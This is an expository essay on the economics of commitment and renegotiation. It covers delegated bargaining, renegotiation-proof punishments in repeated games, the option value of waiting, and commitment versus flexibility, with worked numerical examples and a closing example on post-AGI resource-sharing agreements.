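Schelling warned that a commitment is wasted if the other side can't see it. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) finds that, if one looks only at Nash equilibria, an unobservable contract can't commit anyone when the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent.

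Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms that the principal includes purely to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit the agent as a side effect. This is plausible because a rival who knows that a firm has to motivate its managers can guess at the terms without reading them.

Katz's negative answer is also less restrictive than it seems. In the pie game, an 80–20 split is a Nash equilibrium even without a delegate, though it rests on a threat that the responder wouldn't carry out. Koçkesen and Ok (2004), as summarised by Gerratana and Koçkesen, showed that secret contracts can support every Nash outcome of the original game, including those that rest on such threats, because the contract gives someone a reason to carry them out. The result assumes that nobody can renegotiate.

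A party might also announce one contract and secretly sign another. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, model two principals whose agents compete with each other. The principals announce contracts in public, but each can secretly renegotiate with its own agent, both before and after the agent learns its private information. Caillaud and colleagues find that the announcements can still have an effect, depending on whether a more aggressive move by one agent makes the other want to be more or less aggressive, and on whether the rival's actions help or harm the principal directly. In their model, the possibility of renegotiation is crucial to this effect. An announced contract can matter because it stays in force unless the agent agrees to replace it, so any secret replacement has to be at least as good for the agent.

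Gerratana and Koçkesen's later paper, *Commitment without Reputation*, covers games in which the players themselves have private information and can sign renegotiable contracts. If the first mover can observe the contract, the second mover earns the highest payoff possible with any strategy that would survive renegotiation, given that the first mover responds in its own interest. An observable contract lets the second mover choose what the first mover expects of it, as long as the contract would survive renegotiation. If the contract is secret, the second mover may be unable to change the first mover's expectation that it will give in.

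### Delegates in the laboratory

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, studied a take-it-or-leave-it game in which either the proposer or the responder could act through a delegate. In Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, delegates whose incentives the other side could observe benefited whichever side used them. Commitment theory explains the benefit to responders but not to proposers, who already move first and have no use for a commitment device. Fershtman and Gneezy suggest that responders may be less inclined to punish a greedy proposer when a refusal would also hurt the proposer's delegate. Proposers benefited whether delegation was mandatory or optional.

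In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, unobserved delegation by the responder lowered the responder's share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. This fits how people play the game in person. Chlaß and Miettinen note that offers in such experiments average 40% to 50% of the pie, and that responders are very likely to refuse offers of 20% or less. A human responder therefore has a credible threat even without a contract. Using a delegate weakens that threat, and a contract the proposer can't see doesn't restore it. Fershtman and Gneezy set their result against the criticism that unobservable contracts can't commit anyone, since hidden delegation did affect the bargain, although to the responder's disadvantage.

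When both sides can delegate, they face a version of the problem from the previous section. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose how to pay the managers who would set output. One contract rewarded only profit. The other added a bonus for sales, which should lead a manager to produce more and the rival to produce less. In theory, both owners choose the bonus, both firms overproduce, and both earn less than they would have without it. In the experiment, owners rarely chose the bonus, and they were right not to, because managers who faced a rival with a different contract didn't behave as the theory predicts. If the opponent's negotiator doesn't back down, a tough contract brings no advantage and makes the conflict more damaging.

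Landeo and Spier (2012), in *It Takes Three to Tango*, tested renegotiation directly, using contracts under which a buyer must pay damages for leaving a seller. For example, a seller can make a product for 70 and has a contract to sell it for 100, with damages of 50 if the buyer leaves. A new firm offers the product for 60. Switching would cost the buyer 110 in total, so the seller and buyer's contract forces the new firm to cut its price to 50 to win the sale.

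But suppose the buyer and seller can renegotiate once the new firm has named its price of 60. If the seller cuts the damages to 35, the buyer switches and pays 95 instead of 100. The seller collects 35 in damages instead of earning 30 by supplying the product. Both are 5 better off, and the new firm doesn't have to lower its price. Landeo and Spier found, as theory predicts, that renegotiation weakened the commitment power of the damages clause. This is the most direct experimental support here for the view that people undo commitments that no longer serve them, though the commitment did not fail completely, as it did in the pie example.

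### What can stop the parties from rewriting

One party may refuse a new contract even when the two would jointly gain from it. In *Commitment Value of Contracts under Renegotiation Constraints*, Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) study a case that doesn't depend on hidden information. As Gerratana and Koçkesen describe the model, the parties observe the first mover's action and can write it into the contract, but they can't transfer utility to each other. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo show that, for a certain class of games, a contract can then serve as a commitment even though the parties are free to renegotiate it.

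The pie example shows why transfers matter. Suppose a city has given an official the final say over a deal, and the proposer offers 10. The official would lose face by accepting and would want at least 3 in compensation. The city would pay 3 to gain 10, but the law forbids such payments. So the official refuses, even though the 10 could have satisfied both of them. A party with no money to pay would have the same difficulty.

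Lack of time can also keep a contract from being rewritten. In the pie example, the principal and the delegate would have to agree on new terms between the offer and the reply. If the offer lapses before the delegate can reach the principal, the old terms still apply. Schelling's purchasing agent was protected in this way because the board could not meet for months.

Renegotiation that ends before the bargaining starts does no such damage. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can observe and renegotiate their managers' contracts until the final versions become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can also use them to coordinate on any market outcome that gives them at least the profit they would have made without renegotiation, including the outcome that maximises their joint profit.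 This supports a narrower version of the counterclaim, that bargainers can gain by keeping their commitments open to change for a while, provided the commitments become final before anyone acts on them.

Private information protects a contract from renegotiation only while it stays private, and the parties' reasons for wanting the contract can change as they learn more. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* gives the example of a contract that balances efficiency against risk sharing. Once the parties know how the risk turned out, they no longer have the same reason to keep that balance and will presumably renegotiate.

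Finally, one of the parties may gain from rigidity. A delegate that negotiates for many clients may refuse a waiver to protect its reputation, as Schelling's specialist firms would, though this depends on how parties behave when they meet repeatedly. People may also dislike reopening an agreement. In an experiment on promises reported in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang found that many subjects did not renegotiate even though they had no strategic reason to hold back. Most subjects made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost. The mere opportunity to renegotiate also made people more trustworthy. A principal and a delegate who cared only about their own payoffs would not share this reluctance, so the finding applies more to human contracts than to rational agents in general.

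A bargainer can arrange many of these obstacles to renegotiation in advance. It can hire a delegate it will be unable to reach, choose not to see the offers, or give a veto to someone who profits from refusing. An AI that sets the terms for its successor would have similar choices. A principal that would waive the fine after every low offer therefore has a reason to make sure beforehand that it can't. The counterclaim is wrong about what the parties want when they sign the contract, though it is right about what they want once the offer has arrived.

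Uncertainty about the proposer doesn't necessarily give the responder a reason to stay flexible, though it can be a reason to demand less. Suppose the proposer might have an alternative worth 30, and so would never give up more than 70. A rigid minimum of 80 then sometimes prevents a deal that would have benefited both sides. If the chance of the alternative exceeds one in eight, the responder does better with a rigid minimum of 70, which both kinds of proposer would accept. A responder known to be flexible would still get next to nothing, because either kind of proposer would offer as little as possible.

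## A punishment that both sides would rather cancel

The principal and the delegate could waive their fine without asking the proposer. When two parties threaten each other directly, however, they can cancel a threat only if the party that made it agrees. This requirement does not protect the threat if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as well. Economists have worked this out mainly for repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can punish each other for past conduct.

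The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the table lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so players who meet only once both defect and get nothing. If they keep meeting, fear of punishment can make them cooperate. How well this works depends on their patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. A payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today.

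### Why permanent defection fails

The players could plan to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect forever after that. Cooperation earns each player 2 per period, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. So nobody gains by defecting if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, or equivalently if δ is at least 1/3. Neither player would abandon the punishment alone, because a player who expects the other to defect does best to defect too. The plan is therefore subgame perfect.

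But they may well abandon it together. Once someone has cheated, the plan gives both players 0 forever, though they could get 2 each per period by cooperating again. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk to each other will probably agree to do that. If they believe that cooperation can last, one past offence is no reason to give it up. But a player who expects forgiveness can get 3 by cheating and then go straight back to 2, so the threat no longer deters cheating.

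Ray's (2006) lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show the same problem in a game played only twice. In each round, the players can settle on a good outcome worth 3 to each or a bad one worth 1 to each, and neither player would depart from either outcome alone. They can also cooperate for 4 each, but a player can get 5 by cheating. If the players don't discount the future, they can sustain cooperation in the first round by planning to follow it with the good outcome and to follow cheating with the bad one. Cheating would then gain a player 1 in the first round and lose 2 in the second, so both cooperate and each ends up with 4 + 3 = 7. If they can talk again before the second round, however, they will never choose the bad outcome. Cheating in the first round would then gain 1 and lose nothing, so they have to settle for the good outcome both times, and each gets 6 instead of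 7.

### A penance that the victim wants to collect

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can avoid this loss with a different punishment. After a player cheats, the offender cooperates for one period while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If the offender defects instead of doing penance, the penance starts again in the next period. The table lists the offender's payoff first.

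| | Period of the offence | Next period | Every later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cheating, then permanent defection | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cheating, then penance | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The offender gains 1 now by cheating but loses 3 in the next period, when it gets −1 instead of 2. Cheating brings no net gain if 3δ is at least 1, so δ must again be at least 1/3.

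The offender must also be willing to do the penance. If it defects instead, it gets 0 rather than −1 in that period, but it then has to do penance in the next period and gets −1 rather than 2. The gain is again 1 and the loss 3, so the same condition applies.

The victim gets 3 by carrying out the punishment and only 2 by forgiving the offender at once. It therefore turns down any proposal to forget the matter. The offender would love to start afresh, but it can't do so without the victim's consent. (The victim still regrets the offence. It gets −1 and then 3 over the two periods, when it would have had 2 and 2.)

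When δ is exactly 1/3, the penance and the cooperation that follows are together worth 0 to the offender, the same as permanent defection. Penance can therefore deter even the least patient players whom permanent defection would deter. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives both more than they could secure alone, using punishments that always profit the punisher. This corrected Farrell and Maskin, who acknowledge in their reply to van Damme, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), that they had claimed in early versions of their notes that cooperation in this game would not survive renegotiation.

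### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

A continuation of a plan for a repeated game is what the plan prescribes from some point onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect plan weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another. Bernheim and Ray reached the same definition independently in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

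Permanent defection fails this test because the plan contains one continuation worth 2 per period to each player and another worth 0 to each. The penance plan passes because its punishment leaves the offender worse off than uninterrupted cooperation would, but the victim better off. With δ = 0.9, for example, the continuation that begins with the penance is worth an average of 1.7 per period to the offender and 2.1 to the victim, compared with 2 to each under cooperation.

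The weak test compares a plan's continuations only with each other. Always defecting passes because it has just one continuation, even though both players would prefer the penance plan. A strongly renegotiation-proof plan must pass the weak test and have no continuation that both players would prefer to replace with another plan that passes it. Always defecting fails this stricter test if the players are patient. The penance plan passes because each of its continuations is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would give both players more.

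Farrell and Maskin's main theorem covers two-player games in general. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs that the players want to sustain, each of them more than the player could secure against a hostile opponent. Patient players can sustain them in a weakly renegotiation-proof plan if there is a suitable way to punish each player. To punish the first player, they need a pair of actions that meets two conditions:

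- The first player gets less than v₁, even if it makes its best reply to the second player's action.
- The second player gets at least v₂.

The players repeat these actions for some number of periods and then return to normal. The offender can't escape the punishment by cheating again, and the punisher never loses by continuing it. Almost the same conditions are necessary. If every effective punishment gave the punisher less than its normal payoff, both players would want to end the punishment early.

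Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, corrected a mistake in the proof. At one step, Farrell and Maskin assume that the players can reach a certain average payoff by randomising independently of each other. Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, gives a game in which they can't. Its possible payoffs are (2, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 0), and independent randomising too often leaves both players with nothing. Günther still believed that the original conditions were sufficient, but the 2019 note makes them slightly stricter. At least one of the two punishers must now do strictly better during the punishment than in normal play, as Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) explain in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition easily, since the victim gets 3 during the punishment instead of 2.

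### How renegotiation limits what one side can claim

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, renegotiation rules out permanent defection as a punishment but doesn't rule out any outcome that patient players could otherwise sustain. Usually it does rule out some outcomes, as in Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms that choose how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price is 2 minus total output, so the firms can earn at most 1 between them. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any division of this profit that left both with something.

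Suppose the firms have agreed that the first gets 95% of the profit and the second gets 5%. To keep the second firm from overproducing, the first must be able to hold its profit below 0.05 for a while. It can do so only by producing more than about 1.55, which lowers the price so much that its own profit is at most about 0.69. Both firms would then rather return to the 95–5 split, so the punishment is not credible. The most unequal split they can sustain is 8/9 to 1/9, because the first firm can then produce 4/3 and still earn 8/9 while holding the second to at most 1/9.

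Punishment is harder still if the firms compete on price and all customers buy from the cheaper one. A firm that wants to profit while punishing its rival must charge a price that the rival can slightly undercut, so the rival can earn almost as much as the punisher. The punisher can avoid this by choosing its price at random. The table shows which efficient divisions patient players can sustain in each game.

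| | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Strongly renegotiation-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both players get more than 0 | Both players get more than 0 |
| Firms that choose quantities | Each firm gets more than 1/9 | Each firm gets more than 1/4 |
| Firms that choose prices | Each firm gets more than about 32% | No plan qualifies |

The main problem with the strong version, as the last entry shows, is that sometimes no plan passes it. Random pricing wastes some profit, so during a punishment both firms would prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof plan, and every candidate fails this way once the firms are patient enough. Farrell and Maskin themselves suspect that the strong test is too strict, since the plan both firms would prefer may not be credible either. Bernheim and Ray proposed a compromise that accepts a set of plans if it beats, directly or through a chain of comparisons,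 every rival set that beats it. Such a set always exists. Pei's asymptotic version avoids comparing plans with one another.

Even the weak test can rule out all cooperation. Farrell and Maskin describe a version of stone–scissors–paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they make the same choice. The players could average one half each by taking turns to win. But whatever the punisher does, the offender has a reply that earns at least as much as the punisher gets, so no punishment can favour the punisher. The players can do no better than choose at random, which gives them one third each. However, *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that in almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof plan with a Pareto-efficient outcome. In the stone–scissors–paper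 game, a slight change to the payoffs is enough to make such a plan possible.

An efficient plan may still have to give one side less than it could otherwise get. Kivinen and Kuzmics study a politician who depends on an official's advice but doesn't fully share the official's aims. The politician would ideally get truthful advice and act on it purely in the politician's own interest. A threat to ignore the official for ever after one lie could support this arrangement, but after a lie both would want to cancel it. A punishment that survives renegotiation must leave the politician at least as well off as usual. The politician already gets the best possible outcome, so the punishment would have to be the same behaviour as before, which gives the official a reason to lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the politician must get distinctly less than this ideal, however patient the two are. In the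 efficient plans, the official can be truthful while the politician chooses a compromise between their aims.

Both examples support the counterclaim in a way that the one-off bargaining game did not. A party that claims nearly everything may have no credible way to punish the other, because it would lose too much of what it has by carrying out any effective punishment.

### Disagreement about what players can cancel

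These results assume that players will leave a punishment whenever another continuation of their plan is better for both, which several economists doubt. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, points out that cooperation in a repeated game already depends on players letting the past affect what they do, although the game ahead of them always looks the same. An offence may therefore change what they find credible.

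Pearce therefore allows a plan to contain a punishment that hurts both players. As Farrell and Maskin describe his criterion, players can object only if there is another self-supporting set of plans in which even the worst continuation would be better for both. Permanent defection still fails if δ is above 1/3, because even a continuation that begins with penance gives both players more than 0 on average. But a punishment that hurts both players is allowed if every other self-supporting set of plans needs one at least as harsh. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti took up this approach in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (1993).

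In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, Rabin questions whether the victim would believe an offer to start afresh, since it amounts to a promise not to cheat from a player who has just cheated. Rabin assumes that a player who cheats early will probably be distrusted later. In some games, this assumption allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach, because the players can't easily agree to cancel a punishment. In others, it rules out efficient outcomes even for very patient players.

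Farrell and Maskin summarise a model by Asheim that gives another reason to distrust a fresh start. In it, either player can insist at any time on going back to the original plan. That plan doesn't punish the players if both have departed from it, so one could pretend to accept a fresh start, cheat, and then invoke the plan to escape punishment. The other player foresees this and refuses the fresh start.

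Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model the proposals themselves. At the end of each period, one player may get a chance to propose a new plan, which the other can accept or refuse. The players' shared norm can then reward a refusal and punish the proposer. Suppose that after an offence in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the norm prescribes a course worth an average of 0.5 per period to each player. Both would prefer full cooperation, worth 2 each. But if one of them proposes it and the other refuses, the norm switches to a course worth 0.2 to the proposer and 2.6 to the player who refused. Under this course, the proposer does penance in three of every five periods, and both cooperate in the other two. The other player would therefore refuse, so neither makes the proposal. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding somebody who refuses and exposes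 a bribe that would have benefited both sides.

In Safronov and Strulovici's model, an accepted proposal must take effect, so players cannot ignore every proposal. They find that patient players with frequent chances to propose can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone and more than they would get from the other player's favourite outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes outcomes that leave both players with almost nothing. Kivinen and Kuzmics report little disagreement that a plan must at least be weakly renegotiation-proof, but Safronov and Strulovici reject even that requirement.

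The dispute is over whether two players who would both gain can set their norm aside together. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, players judge each proposal expecting the norm to govern what happens if they refuse it. In Farrell and Maskin's, they move to the better continuation. If the players can discuss the norm as freely as anything else, Farrell and Maskin's assumption seems more natural. Two players would find it harder to set aside a norm that many other people share or that they can't discuss.

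In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson study what happens when renegotiation fails. In their model, the players bargain at the start of every period and can pay each other. If they fail to agree, they may play inefficiently until they next negotiate, as when workers strike or a firm locks them out. The players never disagree in equilibrium, but what would happen if they did affects the terms of their agreement. Each player gets what they would have got from disagreement, plus a fixed share of the gain from agreeing that represents their bargaining power.

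Suppose cooperation is worth 4 in total and disagreement would give each player 0.5. If they share the gain of 3 equally, each ends up with 2. Now suppose that, after an offence, disagreement would give the offender 0 instead. The gain from agreeing rises to 3.5, and the offender gets half of it, so its payoff falls from 2 to 1.75. But if the offender had enough bargaining power to take 90% of the gain, its payoff would fall only from 3.2 to 3.15. A worse disagreement hardly punishes such a player, who recovers most of the loss when the two agree. Miller and Watson find that the players' relative bargaining power can greatly change how much they can achieve together. Their solution exists for every discount factor if the players have finitely many actions, so it avoids the existence problem of the strong test.

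### Threats that pay the threatener

Ray's notes also contain a lending example in which the same threat survives or fails depending on what it costs the lender. The lender chooses which of two projects the borrower invests in. The lender earns the same interest on either, but one is better for the borrower. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a borrower who defaults pays a fixed penalty of 110, so in a single period the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100.

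If they deal twice, the lender can threaten to impose the worse project in the second period after a default in the first. Suppose the borrower earns 30% from the better project and 8% from the worse one. On a second loan of 100, the borrower would earn 22 less from the worse project, so it will now repay up to 132 in the first period to avoid the punishment, and the lender can safely lend 120. The lender loses nothing by carrying out the threat, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. But if the worse project can absorb only 80, the lender would lose 2 in interest by carrying out the threat. Both parties would then prefer the better project, so the threat is no longer credible and the first loan falls back to 100.

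Punishment can benefit the victim instead of hurting it when players can pay each other. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) have a player who breaks the agreement pay the other a fine. If the players are patient and have enough money, strongly renegotiation-proof plans exist and can support any efficient division that gives both more than they could secure alone. This removes the limit on greedy claims, so even a 95–5 split can survive. Unlike the delegate's fine, this one doesn't stand in the way of a deal. Waiving it would not increase the players' combined payoff, so the victim insists on it. Baliga and Evans acknowledge that an offender might refuse to pay such a large fine because it seems unfair, even if refusing leaves it worse off, but they assume that players care only about their own payoffs.

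A threat such as "I will never deal with you again" isn't credible if carrying it out would hurt both sides, because they would renegotiate instead, unless distrust or a shared norm stopped them. A threat of worse terms next time can stay credible, because the bargainer who made it will want to carry it out. A bargainer with threats of that kind can hold out for a large share without having to stop itself from changing its mind later. A one-off bargain offers no later chance to get better terms, so a bargainer there has much more reason to seek a commitment it can't undo.

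## An irreversible demand that could have waited

A bargainer who wants to make an irreversible commitment also has to decide when to make it. Schelling's buyer lost a house he wanted because he made his bet before he knew about the rival offer. Economists have studied this kind of mistake mostly outside bargaining, in decisions about land and investment where nobody else is trying to move first.

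### What waiting is worth when nobody else can move

Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley is worth 50 on average, so planners who compare averages will build the dam. But suppose they can wait a year at no cost and find out what the valley is worth. Half the time they learn that it is worthless, build the dam and get 60. The other half, they keep the valley and get 100. Their average is 80, which is 20 more than they get by building now. Waiting helps because they can still build the dam later, but can't restore the valley once it is flooded.

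Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this reasoning for decisions about developing wild land, and Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD calls this kind of option value "quasi-option value". It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, but not on a dislike of risk, since the planners above care only about averages.

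Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment under uncertainty also finds a positive option value when investment is irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how their version relates to the earlier one. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds an option, which it uses up by building. It should therefore build only if it expects the factory to earn enough to cover the value of the lost option as well as the cost of construction.

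### Demanding 60 from an unknown rival

The same arithmetic applies to a bargaining demand. Suppose a bargainer must divide 100 with a rival who is equally likely to be soft or hard. A soft rival gives in to a demand for 60. A hard rival fights that demand, leaving both with nothing, but will accept 60 for itself. If the bargainer locks in a demand for 60 now, it gets 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average. If it waits until it learns the rival's type, it can take 60 from a soft rival and 40 from a hard one, or 50 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 20 to a bargainer that would otherwise demand 60.

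Half of that gain comes from avoiding a bad demand. Both types would accept a demand for 40, so the bargainer could commit to it at once and be sure of getting it. Learning the rival's type adds only 10 to that.

If there is a chance r that the rival locks in a demand first and leaves the bargainer 10, waiting yields 50(1 − r) + 10r = 50 − 40r.

| Chance that the rival locks in first | Lock in 60 now | Lock in 40 now | Wait |
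|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 10% | 30 | 40 | 46 |
| 25% | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Waiting is better than locking in 60 as long as r, the chance that the rival moves first, is below one half, but it is better than locking in 40 only if r is below one quarter. The limit is much lower when the bargainer is already fairly sure which type of rival it faces. If the rival is 95% likely to be soft, locking in 60 yields 57 on average and learning the rival's type first yields 59. An r of about 4% cancels that gain.

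The value of waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Unlike land, a rival can hide its type. A soft rival who knows that the bargainer is waiting to learn its type has a strong incentive to act hard, because it will then get 60 instead of 40. If soft rivals always succeed in this, waiting yields 40 at most. Waiting is more useful when the information comes from something the rival doesn't control, such as another buyer's offer.

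The bargainer can do better still by committing to a minimum of 40 while staying free to ask for more. A rival that would have moved first can now claim at most 60, which leaves the bargainer 40. Otherwise, the bargainer learns the rival's type and gets 50 on average. The bargainer's average payoff is therefore 50 − 10r, which is better than waiting whenever the rival might move first. Even if soft rivals successfully act hard, the bargainer still gets 40. But the minimum works only if the rival sees it in time, and it is safe only because the bargainer knows that even a hard rival will concede 40.

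A conditional commitment could achieve at least as much as waiting. If an outsider could verify the rival's type, the bargainer could commit now to demanding 60 from a soft rival and 40 from a hard one.

### When uncertainty outweighs the advantage of moving first

In the example, the rival's chance of moving first was given. Economists have also studied markets in which a firm can choose between moving early and staying flexible. According to Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, Spencer and Brander (1992) found in *Pre-commitment and flexibility* that, with linear demand, the leading firm prefers to commit only if uncertainty is not too large.

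A simple case shows how the two considerations compare. Two firms make the same product at no cost. Its price is a − Q + e, where Q is their total output and e is a random shock to demand with mean zero and variance s². One firm can commit to its output before the shock, while the other always chooses afterwards, when it can see both the shock and any commitment the first firm has made.

If the first firm commits to an output q, the second firm's best output is (a + e − q)/2, and the price is also (a + e − q)/2. The first firm's average profit is therefore q(a − q)/2, which is highest when q is a/2, at a²/8.

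If the first firm waits, both firms choose at the same time, knowing demand. Each produces (a + e)/3 and earns (a + e)²/9, so the average profit is (a² + s²)/9. Waiting is therefore better when s² is more than a²/8, which means the standard deviation of the shock is more than about 35% of a.

Only the profit from waiting depends on the variance. A firm that has fixed its output gains as much from a good shock as it loses from an equally bad one. A flexible firm produces more when demand is high and less when it is low, so a good shock raises its profit more than an equally bad one lowers it. The table gives the first firm's profit when a is 12 and demand is equally likely to be higher or lower than expected.

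| | Demand is low | Demand is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock of 3 either way: commit | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| Shock of 3 either way: wait | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| Shock of 6 either way: commit | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| Shock of 6 either way: wait | 4 | 36 | 20 |

In an example Ruble works through, the cost of capacity, rather than demand, is uncertain, and the profits fit the same two formulas. *Stackelberg leadership with demand uncertainty* compares the two firms once demand is known. The first mover keeps its advantage only if demand falls in an intermediate range. If demand is far from what the first mover expected, the second mover earns more because it can adjust.

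Spencer and Brander's leader has to invest either entirely before the shock or entirely after it. In Maggi's model, as Ruble describes it, the leader can invest partly in advance and add more later. In the example with a shock of 6, the first firm could commit to producing at least 3. It would then earn 4.5 when demand is low. When demand is high, it would expand to 6 and earn 36, the same as if it had waited. Its average would be 20.25, slightly more than the 20 it gets by waiting. Maggi showed that some early commitment is always worthwhile as long as even the worst shock leaves the market viable, because, as with the floor of 40, a modest commitment gives the firm some advantage over its rival and the firm rarely regrets it.

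The second firm may be able to commit too. With a shock of 3, each firm earns 17 on average if both wait and 16 if both commit. But a firm that commits against a waiting rival earns 18, and one that waits against a committed rival earns 11.25. Both therefore commit, although each would earn more if both waited, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, find the same pattern when firms choose whether to invest early in capital that lowers their production costs. For two firms with equal costs, the outcome depends on how uncertain demand is:

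- When uncertainty is low, both invest early and both would have earned more by waiting.
- When it is high, both wait.
- In between, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do, so they may both invest early or both wait. They earn more if they both wait.

A firm whose rival invests early will give up flexibility at levels of uncertainty where it would otherwise have waited. A firm with much lower costs than its rival invests early at intermediate levels of uncertainty, while the rival waits.

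High uncertainty thus leads each firm to stay flexible for its own benefit, without a ban or tax on commitment, which the one-off commitment game could not do. But the firm that moves second in these markets still makes a reasonable profit, while a bargainer that moves second may be left with 10 out of 100. Waiting is therefore worth the risk for the bargainer only if there is much more to learn.

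### How much discretion to keep

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how much freedom people should leave themselves when they expect both to learn something useful and to face temptation. In their example, a person will later choose how much to spend and save. By then they will know how urgently they need the money, but they will also be tempted to spend too much. They can remove some of their later options in advance.

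The later self chooses spending c and savings k to maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W measure the value of spending and saving. Here θ is the urgency of spending, which only the later self observes, and β is at most 1, with lower values meaning stronger temptation. The earlier self wants the later self to maximise θU(c) + W(k) instead. If β is 1, the two selves agree and the person should keep every option. If θ is known in advance, the person has nothing to learn and should keep only the best plan.

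When both problems are present, Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Beyond some level, spending exceeds what the earlier self would want, however urgent the need turned out to be. Being free to spend that much doesn't help the person respond to new information, so they lose nothing by giving it up. Under a condition on how the needs are distributed, the minimum is the only restriction the person needs, and they should leave themselves free to save any amount above it.

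Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the paper's other results. They showed that the best arrangement can involve "money burning", in which the person wastes some resources, for instance by paying a penalty to spend more. A commitment that one can break by paying a penalty is sometimes better than a fixed limit, even though the penalty benefits nobody.

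Amador and colleagues apply the same analysis to constitutions that limit government spending. Halac and Yared extend it to persistent shocks. They note that a constitution can't specify the right policy for every shock, so it may be best to leave governments some discretion.

A bargainer will similarly know more about its rival later but may also be too ready to give in by then, like the principal who would waive the fine after every low offer. It could therefore rule out the concessions that it already thinks it should refuse whatever it learns, and leave the rest open.

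Unlike a savings rule, which affects only the saver, a bargaining floor also affects the rival. A rival who sees the floor has no reason to offer less, so a floor is more useful in bargaining than in saving. But a rival who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer exactly the floor, as the proposer did when the delegate's minimum was 80. In that case, discretion above the floor is worth nothing. How much discretion to keep depends on both who makes the final offer and how much there is to learn.

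### Deals that are possible only before the parties know

In all these cases, information helps whoever receives it to choose better, but it can also make a deal impossible. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before a fire, but not once they know whether the house has burned down. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research organisation Forethought applies this point to agreements about the world after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would greatly accelerate its own development. Forethought argues that some valuable agreements will no longer be available if society puts off lasting commitments until it knows more, as many people think it should.

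Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Suppose one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage without a deal, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side is risk-averse and values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is then worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100, so both would much prefer 5,000 each.

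The table shows how the surplus from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 after each side has received the least it would accept.

| Chance that the US would win | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

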